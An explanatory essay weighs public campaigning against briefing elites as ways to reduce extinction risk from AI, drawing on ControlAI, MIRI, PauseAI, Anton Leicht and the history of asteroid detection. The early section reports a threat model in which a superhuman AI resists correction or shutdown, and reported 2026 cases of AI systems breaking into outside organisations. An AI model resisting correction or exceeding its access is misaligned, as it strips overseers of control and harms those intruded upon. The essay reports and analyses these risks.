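# Public awareness and elite awareness as ways to reduce risks from advanced technology

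## Who can be made aware of a risk, and how that could reduce it

People who fear a catastrophe from a new technology can use information to prevent it in two broad ways. In a public strategy, campaigners inform and organise citizens, who then press those in power to act. In an insider strategy, campaigners inform and advise those in power directly and make little appeal to anyone else. Those in power, or elites, are the officials, lawmakers, executives, funders, military leaders and leading researchers whose positions let them make or strongly shape decisions. A campaign can do both, but money spent on one strategy can't be spent on the other, and people who agree about the danger often disagree about how to divide it.

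A campaigner with a year's funding can pay for videos and advertisements that reach several million citizens, or hire a few advisers to meet individually with a few hundred decision-makers. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), has done both with fewer than 15 staff. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026. Over the same period, it worked on 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total, and over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its online tools to contact their lawmakers. These figures are the group's own, and they don't show whether the public campaign or the briefings did more good.

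### The risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style state that lasted ten years, though either would be horrible. Campaigners therefore have no earlier existential catastrophe to point to.

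Some researchers think that frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, poses such a risk. The handful of companies that build these systems train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and these researchers argue that nobody can yet reliably check what aims a system picks up in the process. In their view, slightly wrong aims do limited damage while people can still correct the system or turn it off, but a system better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might resist correction, since it could pursue almost any aim better by staying in operation. Their concern grows as AI takes over more of the work of building its successors, because capability could then rise faster than people can test it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses that possibility. Its co-authors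 include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases of AI systems breaking into outside organisations, including OpenAI's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in July. These cases show systems overstepping their bounds, but concluding from them that AI could cause extinction is a large step, and many experts do not take it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the risk seriously, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they cite surveys in which both experts and the public judge an AI catastrophe unlikely.

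### The audiences and what each can decide

Citizens vote, write to their representatives, give money, protest, and choose what to buy. Occasionally they decide an issue directly. Senator Bernie Sanders claimed in a December 2026 Senate speech, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *AI Is A National Emergency*, that voters in 46 of 47 communities had just chosen to halt or limit data centre construction. Citizens have no comparable say over how a company trains a model.

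Lawmakers can pass laws, set budgets and call hearings, while officials write the detailed rules, run testing bodies and buy systems for the state. Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence, which he plans to reintroduce in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), but it would need a majority to pass. Ministers usually decide far more than backbenchers, which matters when judging ControlAI's work in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) found at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI, which mostly briefed backbenchers and peers.

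Company leaders can decide without a vote when their own company trains a model, whether to release it and how many staff work on safety, but they don't control other companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in an essay that the company had moved early training of its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help build later ones. In the same essay he called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

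Funders have less visible power. Philanthropists decide which research groups and campaigns get funded, and investors decide which companies can afford to build their next model. Military leaders decide which systems to buy, how much control to give them and how to respond to a rival's progress. Established researchers choose what to study, what to publish and what to refuse to build. They also endorse public warnings, and the other audiences rely on those endorsements when they cannot judge the argument themselves. Students choosing a career have almost no influence now, but some will join these other groups in ten or twenty years, so informing them helps only if the danger is not close.

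### From awareness to a decision

Awareness means knowing that a risk is claimed and roughly why, which is less than believing it, ranking it high or acting on it. A warning that ends up lowering a risk usually has to pass through a chain:

awareness → belief → salience → action → decision

It can break at every step, among elites as well as citizens. Even the first step, awareness, is hard to measure. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* rests on a small online survey that asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who named AI as aware. This method counts people as unaware if they know the claim that AI could cause extinction but think other dangers are likelier, a possibility that the earlier post *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* acknowledges.

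Information changes people's beliefs about risk to some extent. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, in which headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe, though people stayed much more worried about harms already present. Some officials are no easier to convince than the public. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. On average the officials moved their estimates towards the findings, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

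Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, for example when they vote. A recession can therefore drive immigration out of voters' minds even if nothing about immigration has changed, as political scientists at Good Authority (2024) explain. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking for the country's most important problem, but critics say this question confuses how much people care with how badly things are going. Concern about AI has tended not to become salience. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% across various polls, yet when they surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Concern may have grown since. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they worried about a threat to human survival,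 but this measures concern rather than how they rank AI against other issues. A minister can likewise be persuaded by the argument but busy with a hospital crisis.

People who care strongly about an issue are likelier to contact officials or join protests, and small groups of them can defeat a majority that cares less. Good Authority gives American gun control as an example. Conviction does not always lead to action, though. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said that those who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", a remark that appears in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

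In the last step, action has to influence a decision. Politicians gauge public opinion more accurately when they think an issue matters to voters, but not necessarily when it really does, according to Butler, Walgrave and colleagues. Voters can therefore care about an issue for some time before their representatives notice. Efforts by insiders can also stall at this step. In March 2026, British MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. As of early May, the House of Commons had not considered it.

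### A formula for comparing the routes

A simple product puts the two strategies on one scale:

**effect = people reached × share who act × effect of each act on the decision × direction**

Direction is positive if the act protects people and negative if it hastens the danger. The numbers below are invented, and both routes are assumed to cost the same and have a positive direction.

| | Public route | Elite route |
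|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000,000 citizens | 200 lawmakers |
| Share who act | 0.1% contact a lawmaker | 20% act |
| Acts | 10,000 contacts | 40 lawmakers' actions |

The two routes are equal if one lawmaker's action moves the decision as much as 250 contacts from citizens (10,000 divided by 40). The briefings do four times as much good as the public campaign if a lawmaker's action is worth 1,000 contacts, and a fifth as much if it is worth 50.

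Real cases suggest how far off the invented numbers might be. ControlAI's 30,000 citizens are 0.15% of the 20 million subscribers, close to the 0.1% in the table, although subscribers are not the same as viewers and many of the 30,000 may never have seen a video. For the elite route, lgonza reports that about 48.5% of British lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed its statement after a briefing. The source is not neutral, since its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and signing a statement takes less commitment than fighting for a law.

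The Brazilian research is a harder test because it measured policy. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap and well-tested way to collect more tax. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Attending raised the chance that a town was using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. At that rate, 200 mayors attending would lead to about 20 extra adoptions, and 200 invitations would lead to fewer than eight. Because many towns would have used the letters without the session, the formula's second term should count only people who would not have acted anyway.

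The exchange rate of 250 is the least certain of these numbers. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails to lawmakers, which produced 5 to 10 signatures according to the estimate lgonza gives. Each signature therefore took 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly two briefings. Field experiments in American states suggest that lawmakers can be influenced with far fewer messages per vote. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a Michigan campaign for an anti-bullying law that had constituents telephone randomly chosen legislators, with a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls each. The calls made legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. At 22 calls per legislator, that is about 190 calls for each extra vote. An earlier experiment in New Hampshire, which *Writing your representatives* compares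 with the Michigan one, found a 20-point increase from about three messages per legislator, or about 15 messages for each extra vote.

A campaigner cannot settle this choice with estimates that range from 15 to 2,000. Part of the gap comes from the subject, because few people had firm views on the Michigan bill, while AI has become the kind of publicised and divisive issue on which Bergan expects contacts to matter less. The estimates also involve different acts, and a legislator risks less by voting for a popular school measure than by signing a warning about extinction.

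The Michigan results also show a flaw in the multiplication. Legislators who got 65 calls were no more likely to back the bill than those who got 22. The formula counts every act equally, but the first few letters on a neglected subject may have most of the effect. Lawmakers' actions often don't add up neatly either, since forty willing members can be enough to win a committee vote but too few to win on the floor. The two routes can also reinforce each other, as when constituents' letters persuade a lawmaker to accept a briefing that she would otherwise have declined. The product is most useful for showing which number two people disagree about.

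### Where the views part

One such number is the share of citizens who will ever act, which depends on whether the public can understand the risk. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an online essay that leans towards the insider strategy, argues that most people focus on what affects their daily lives and will care about extinction only after AI has done severe and concrete harm, which may be too late. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that many technical and policy people underestimate what the public can understand.

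Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions, rather than public opinion, decide policy when an issue has low salience. They conclude that campaigners must raise the issue's salience, but the same research could also be a reason to appeal directly to elites.

Mass attention might also polarise the subject along party lines, so that one party opposes safety measures because the other supports them. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* emphasises this danger but admits that AI has already become politicised without much help from campaigners. If so, avoiding public campaigns now does less to prevent polarisation than it once did.

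Insider work assumes that elites who learn of a risk will act on it without public pressure. The essay's best examples are asteroids and biological weapons, which officials dealt with although voters never demanded it. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US draws the opposite lesson from fossil fuel companies, which knew about the harm and lied. Both may be right about their own cases, since those companies had a financial interest in hiding the harm and asteroids involve no such interest.

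A warning can also increase a risk by drawing people towards a danger they would otherwise have overlooked (an attention hazard). For example, a general who hears that AI could outthink any opponent might decide to acquire it.

The routes also differ in how long they take, which matters a lot to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. British campaigners founded the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. Transformer calls that pace too slow for anyone who thinks the threat from AI is imminent. ControlAI collected signatures from 125 British lawmakers in sixteen months, but no law has resulted yet.

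## The case for informing decision-makers and experts first

People who favour the insider strategy say the subject is hard to understand. The argument that AI could cause extinction has many steps and the remedies are technical, so someone who understands only half of it may demand something useless or harmful. Supporters therefore think a few hundred powerful people who understand the problem well would help more than millions who have heard a slogan.

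### Early statements

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, but its final chapter focuses on a much smaller group. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, he wanted a capable support base of people who take the future seriously and can respond when new arguments change their understanding, such as an informed and discerning network of donors. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, recounts a story from his Oxford research institute that the university seated donors beside its more exciting academics, and that his talk of existential risk won over one donor, James Martin. The profile adds that memories are hazy after two decades.

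Experts were another audience. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom hoped that AI researchers would learn how a superintelligent system might fail, and suggested drawing talented people into safety research without telling them what to work on. He also argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would lower existential risk overall, even if faster development is itself dangerous, because the safety field was so much smaller. If there were, hypothetically, 100 safety researchers and 10,000 developers, the newcomers would double the number of safety researchers but increase the number of developers by only 1%.

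Bostrom later said, in Fitch's interview *Letter from Utopia*, that influential people now took the problem seriously and that the challenge was to channel their concern. He feared that developers who felt vilified would unite in denying any risk, which would end discussion with the people who most needed to have it. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on another interview, describes his further worry that excessive alarm might stop humanity from ever building advanced AI. He thought this was unlikely but would be a tragedy.

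The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and funded much early AI safety work, had a more general argument for small audiences. Vaughan (2017), of the movement's Centre for Effective Altruism, set it out in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Fidelity is how much of an idea survives when it passes from one person to another. As a hypothetical example, if each retelling keeps 90% of the detail, 59% is left after five retellings, but if each keeps 60%, only 8% is left. Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it can carry, whether the setting lets people change their minds, and whether the speaker can correct misunderstandings. A long conversation does far better on all four criteria than a political argument on Twitter.

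The movement had learned this from its own publicity. Its philosophers had argued, in a 15-page journal article, that some people could do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving the money away. Headline writers turned this into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan worried that people who first met an idea in such a form might reject it and be harder to win over later, so publicity could shrink its eventual following. The centre moved from mass media towards books, podcasts and conferences. According to *EA will likely get more attention soon*, most effective altruist organisations sought little or no press coverage for several years. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) objected that the movement had adopted these habits too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs.

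Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted the warning to spread widely without losing fidelity. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) asked nearly everyone to help spread it, but in enough detail that listeners could defend it in a long argument. He thought that shouting that AI should be illegal could do more harm than good. The audience that worried him most was government, especially national security officials, who might hear that AI is powerful and conclude that their country must build it first. The fidelity argument therefore doesn't automatically favour informing elites first, because a minister with twenty minutes for a briefing may take away as little as someone watching a video, and can do far more harm by acting on a misunderstanding.

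### A small audience and a quiet issue

The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that if AI safety becomes a party issue, even the party that supports it will fit AI policy into its existing ideology and neglect any danger that doesn't fit. Campaigners could try to stay neutral, but the author doubts they would manage it, since they would have to leave every other cause they care about out of the campaign and get their allies to do the same.

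The post's second argument, that voters rarely care about remote risks, implies that raising public awareness works only if AI becomes dangerous gradually. The author cites the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison with pandemics and asteroids, which come in many sizes, so people are likely to experience a small disaster before a large one. AI that escapes human control might be all or nothing. The author became less sure of this argument because climate activism mobilised many people over a largely future danger.

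The third consideration is speed. The post argues, without much evidence, that lobbying a few hundred people should take less time than changing the minds of millions. It also suggests that officials might act unprompted because they want to avoid future scandals, keep the country strong and protect the economy. The author thinks voters had little influence on the 2023 American executive order on AI or the controls on chip exports.

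*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* partly tests the first two arguments by presenting people in several countries with competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to mobilise politically, which supports the insiders' doubts about rallying large numbers of voters. Support for the extreme petitions also fell, so opinion became less polarised, the opposite of the effect feared in the forum post. This weakens the fear of polarisation but does not remove it, because the study concerned economic effects and an experiment cannot reproduce years of party leaders taking opposite sides.

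### Asteroids as a test

Asteroid detection is the forum post's clearest example of a risk that officials handled without popular demand. In 1990 the House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find more of the asteroids that might hit Earth. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), proposed six dedicated telescopes for about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them. NASA did not build the network, even though experts had reached the right committee.

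In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That summer the House science committee asked NASA to plan a ten-year catalogue of objects more than a kilometre wide whose orbits cross Earth's. In May 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* opened that May and July. They may have made the funding easier to defend, but the committee had asked for the catalogue four years before either appeared.

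The survey worked and was cheap. By 2011 NASA estimated that it had found 93% of the kilometre-wide asteroids, slightly behind schedule. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme's annual budget had risen from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million. In 2022, in the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid, a NASA spacecraft hit a small one and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

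The forum post is right that no mass movement or election produced any of this. But the danger was easy to see when Congress acted, because a comet had just hit Jupiter. The problem was also unusually easy. No company profits from asteroid impacts, and astronomers can calculate the odds and count how many of the large objects they have found. Even so, progress slowed once the task grew. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and in 2025 it still had found fewer than half. Few voters knew about the deadline, so politicians faced almost no consequences when NASA missed it.

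### Leicht's case against a movement

The fullest case against a public campaign is *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie who writes about AI politics. At the time, the campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and the protest group PauseAI was growing. Leicht observes that most public support for regulating AI does not come from fear of losing control of it. A large movement would therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and keep its message simple enough for all of them.

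Leicht first argues that such a movement could not keep up with the policies it needs to support. People join for a specific demand and see any change to it as betrayal, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, its demands would already have been unworkable. Leicht compares the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy but, he says, could not move them on to another. That example is weaker now, because Nigel Farage, the former leader of the anti-EU party UKIP, has since won over much of the same electorate with Reform UK, which campaigns heavily on immigration and came first in the English local elections of May 2025. Movements can evidently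 change their demands, though nothing in that case suggests that they do so in response to technical evidence.

Campaigners could avoid the problem by choosing a demand that doesn't depend on technical details, such as a ban on superintelligence. Leicht argued in a mid-2026 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk that no government will pass an indefinite halt that would crash its stock market, though he was more open to a coordinated slowdown. The disagreement is then about whether a simple demand can win, rather than whether a movement can stick to it.

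Leicht also argues that a movement to reduce extinction risk has no shared way of telling whether its last victory helped, because nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone agreed to measure progress by road deaths. Some apparent victories might even do harm. For example, strict rules on releasing AI models could lead companies to keep their most capable systems for internal use, where outsiders see less of them and they could still be stolen or escape control.

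A movement without a clear measure is easier for other causes to take over. Leicht expects labour, environmental and anti-corporate groups to steer it because they have simpler stories and more members. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quotes Leicht as saying that the environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies. The partners' interests diverge. Leicht told ChinaTalk that someone worried about jobs could be satisfied with a ban on AI agents in workplaces, while companies went on building more powerful systems in private. Someone worried about extinction would gain very little from that ban.

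One concern is that astroturfing (organised and funded advocacy presented as spontaneous public feeling) could undermine the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because the opposition looked like real grassroots anger. A lawmaker who gets 5,000 calls cares less about the callers' own votes than about what the calls suggest many silent voters think. The calls lose their value as evidence if a funded campaign could have produced them regardless of what those voters think.

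Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much value it loses:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the calls if the public is angry ÷ chance of the calls if it is not)**

Suppose the lawmaker starts with a 20% belief that voters are angry, or odds of 1 to 4. If the calls are ten times as likely when voters are angry as when they are not, the odds become 10 to 4 and her belief rises to 71%. If organisers can generate calls so easily that anger makes them only twice as likely, her belief rises to 33%. If the calls are equally likely whether or not voters are angry, it stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Leicht thinks paid organising can make even unpaid calls less convincing, since the lawmaker cannot tell the two apart.

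He overstates the damage in one respect, because lawmakers can also read polls, which show widespread concern about AI and which campaigners can't fill with their own supporters. But polls are poor at measuring how much people care, and unprompted calls are most informative about this. ControlAI's online tools for writing to lawmakers are therefore open to the objection too. They make it easier to send a message, so each message reveals less about how much its sender cares.

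Leicht's last argument is that protest will discredit experts. A movement's most confrontational members can help or harm its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Research on this effect suggests that moderates can benefit if outsiders see them as clearly separate from the radicals. Leicht doubts that AI safety could achieve this separation, because the same funders would support both protesters and policy groups, and because few outsiders know enough to tell them apart.

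Events since then have partly supported his view. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, and that PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. The Center for AI Safety, a more conventional group, had earlier parted ways with its new director of public engagement after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. Moderates clearly fear being associated with violence. It is harder to show that this association has reduced their influence, since a few months after the attack Leicht himself described senior American officials as newly engaged with AI risk.

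### Narrow groups and quiet bargaining

Leicht prefers that citizens take part in AI policy through organisations that speak for a particular constituency on a particular issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by backing legislation on child sexual abuse material. Such a group's members have an obvious interest in the issue, so opponents find it harder to call the group a front. It can also stop when its bill passes, and its mistakes don't harm safety researchers. The weakness of this approach is that preventing extinction has no obvious constituency. Narrow groups can provide allies on related issues, but insiders would still have to add the measures against catastrophe themselves.

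By April 2026, AI was becoming a prominent political issue whether or not anyone organised a movement, and Leicht adjusted his advice. *Seductive Salience* distinguishes policies that need public attention from policies that attention is likely to spoil. Large-scale redistribution after job losses would need voters' support. Safety rules for frontier AI and international treaties need precision, and he would keep them out of elections for as long as possible, if necessary by using political donations to steer candidates towards other topics. He also thinks public anger is more useful for stopping a policy than for designing one. Artists in Nashville and people who feared extinction could both oppose the ban on state laws, but they had no shared proposal to replace it.

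Leicht admits that this position is uncomfortable in a democracy. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term and let voters judge the result, and that he wants to delay the public's say only for a while. This reply works better for ordinary legislation than for the risk in question. Voters can reverse a bad tax at the next election, but there may not be another election if the insiders' safety rules fail in the way they fear.

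### Dependence on industry

Insiders need access, and AI companies control much of it. The companies hold the models that researchers want to examine, employ many of the leading experts, and meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. Critics conclude that insiders will either soften their advice to keep their access or find that nobody follows it.

Critics can find plenty of support in the history of the field. Bostrom hoped that the people building AI and the people worried about it would become one community, and to some extent they did. According to Transformer, *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard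 Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, added that outsiders struggle to tell the community's good intentions from a deliberate pursuit of power.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, says that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI. He says policy organisations worry so much about respectability that they act as if the difficulty were persuading policymakers, rather than telling them. If he is right, insiders are silencing themselves, and companies don't need to do it. Nearly half of previously uncommitted British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing, which lends him some support but also shows that an insider can speak bluntly and still get a hearing.

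Leicht replies that safety advocates are in a stronger position than poor charities fighting the tobacco industry. They have generous funding, worked-out proposals and sympathetic officials, and companies have a reason to compromise with them, because angry voters could later demand laws that are much worse for business. He also thinks that good safety policy needs only "technocratic, policymaker-level awareness", and he told ChinaTalk in mid-2026 that this was arriving. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown such skill at hacking that alarmed banks contacted the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles became closely involved. The banks feared losses of their own, so their warning did not depend on the goodwill of AI companies. But it came only after a working demonstration, and Leicht complains that the resulting policy focuses too heavily on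 hacking to suit other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

The first half of his reply also depends on the public more than it seems to. Companies bargain with moderate insiders because they fear what voters might do, so the insiders' leverage comes from public anger that they have chosen not to organise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the result. Leicht concedes part of the difficulty, telling the same publication that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between people who consider themselves insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

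## The case for building public pressure

The practical argument for a public strategy is that if companies bargain with safety advocates because they fear voters, someone has to give them reason to fear voters. A company that slows down can lose customers and investors to a rival, and a general who holds back may face an enemy who did not. Explaining the danger to executives and generals does not change these incentives, but voters, customers and workers can change them by penalizing those who go ahead.

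A separate argument is that people whose lives are at stake have a right to know about the danger and to have a say in it, whether or not this lowers the risk. If officials were about to sign a secret treaty that was certain to remove the danger, this argument for telling the public would still apply, even though telling them would no longer be needed to reduce the risk. If citizens heard the whole case and voted to accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for faster medical progress, they would have exercised their right, but the campaign to reduce the risk would have failed.

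### Outside pressure and inside work

Campaigners point first to the industry's money. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had declared more than $75 million by April 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks safety advocates cannot match that power by persuasion and need allies that have their own members.

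Holly Elmore of PauseAI US set out a fuller case in 2023, arguing that public advocacy complements insider work. Her model is the animal welfare movement, where she worked before. The Humane League both negotiates with food companies and protests against them, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere breaks into factory farms at night to film conditions. Companies make welfare commitments more readily when the alternative is worse publicity. Elmore expects AI companies to respond the same way. At the time, the testing group ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, depended on companies for access to their models. She argued that under enough public pressure, companies would ask for testing to prove that their products were safe.

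Elmore also answers the worry that a mass audience will garble the message. She argues that advocates only need to communicate what a law should achieve, while legislators and specialists write the details. "Pause AI" suits this approach because a listener who half understands it will still want companies to slow down. Someone who half understands a call to solve AI's technical safety problems might take it as a reason to build more capable systems. Even clumsy rules could help by causing delay. Her example is American environmental law, under which federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an impact assessment.

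However, delay helps only if it applies to the most capable systems everywhere. If one state is slow to grant a permit, the data centre may be built in another. Elmore wants a global pause, but she acknowledges that if it limited computing power while researchers kept improving their algorithms, the first training run after it ended could produce a sudden jump in capability. She suggests raising the limit in small scheduled steps. Her answer to polarisation is less complete. In her worst case, Donald Trump adopts the slogan and his opponents start favouring faster AI to spite him. She thinks AI will become partisan with or without campaigners, and that a politically mixed coalition is the best available protection.

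### The right to know and to decide

Elmore says it feels wrong to withhold a warning from the public, but she makes an exception when experts are on course to solve the problem in a way that requires secrecy. That exception would cover the example of the secret treaty. Other campaigners focus on consent. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, objects that companies are reshaping society without anyone's agreement. The British group Pull the Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies on AI, according to Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), an unsigned news page. In such an assembly, randomly chosen people would hear evidence for several days and then make a decision that the government must carry out.

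An assembly partly answers the insiders' complaint that the subject is too hard for the public, because its members would spend far longer on the evidence than a minister does in a briefing. It also shows that the right to decide does not depend on a protest movement. The right to know is even easier to honour. Experts can do so by publishing their estimates and answering questions honestly, without having to persuade anyone to care.

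It is harder to settle who is entitled to decide. A system built in California could kill people in Lagos, who can't vote in American elections and would also be left out of a British assembly. The argument from consent also applies to halting AI, which would deprive some people of possible benefits, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Leaving the decision to insiders would not solve these problems, because they consult even fewer people. But the problems do mean that anyone who appeals to consent must accept an informed public's decision to continue, and few campaigners for a pause say they would.

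### MIRI turns to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its first 24 years on the technical question of how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. It began cutting back this research in late 2020 and started moving into communications and policy in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that the research was progressing far too slowly, and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI development. Even with the new work, the institute expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, within the range of the previous five years.

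MIRI's 2024 communications strategy targets both policymakers and the public. Policymakers are the main audience because MIRI expects the usual bargaining to reduce any safety law to a useless compromise unless legislators personally understand that the technology could kill them and their children. The public matters because elected politicians want to please their constituents, and because a drastic measure is easier to discuss when people openly demand it. MIRI leaves protests to groups it thinks are better at them.

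MIRI also rejects advice to be diplomatic. It argues that plenty of organisations already offer a milder message, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, and that a mild message cannot motivate something as costly as a worldwide halt. MIRI accepts that bluntness may lose it some invitations in the short term. It is betting that a politician who hears the full claim will be shocked into acting rather than dismiss the speaker.

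Blunt writing was still hard to produce. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes a team that began the year with two people. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread their arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. The team missed its launch date for a new website, and some members were disappointed by how little they had published.

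*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Soares, reached a much larger audience in 2025. It made the New York Times bestseller list, drew sharply divided reviews, and interested politicians and activists. Transformer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders met both men at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and that Soares spoke the next month at a protest outside Anthropic's office. Sanders has since proposed banning superintelligence, though he may have needed little persuading, since he had campaigned against unaccountable billionaires for decades. The protest attracted a couple of hundred people at most, which suggests that few people who read about extinction go on to protest.

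### Jobs, children and data centres

Sherman was one reader who did become an activist. He worked in television and video in Baltimore and says he knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. He is also the public engagement director whom the Center for AI Safety dropped over his remarks about burning down laboratories. Extinction is still his main concern, but he told Transformer that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". He would seek out parents who worry about their children and residents who oppose a data centre, and he thinks the main task is to persuade them that they can make a difference.

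McCoy gives a political organiser's reason for the same approach: the people most directly affected will fight hardest. He calls job losses, surveillance, data centres and harm to children the symptoms of AI, and sees the disease as a small group of investors and executives who are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. On this view, people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction already have the same opponent.

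Few people dispute that campaigns about extinction risk draw small crowds. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British trial in which extinction mobilised people least of the AI harms tested. It puts attendance at PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, at around 300, though Intelligibberish counted 500. The disagreement is over whether a broader coalition would put extinction risk on the political agenda or drop it. Leicht expects the larger partners to take over. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm such an alliance, and said the two sides already disagree about data centres' water use.

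The answer probably depends on what the coalition demands. Unlike the workplace ban in Leicht's example, a limit on training more capable models would help both people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction. PauseAI US therefore lets people join for any reason as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, according to its organising director, Felix De Simone. This keeps the group's demand from being diluted but limits its size, since a parent who only wants age checks has little reason to march for a global pause.

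Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement could contain very different groups because they all wanted to slow and reverse warming. Striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence have no equivalent goal. She suggests they meet regularly to look for one, though she is not sure it exists. Her organisation wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests about AI were still scattered and local.

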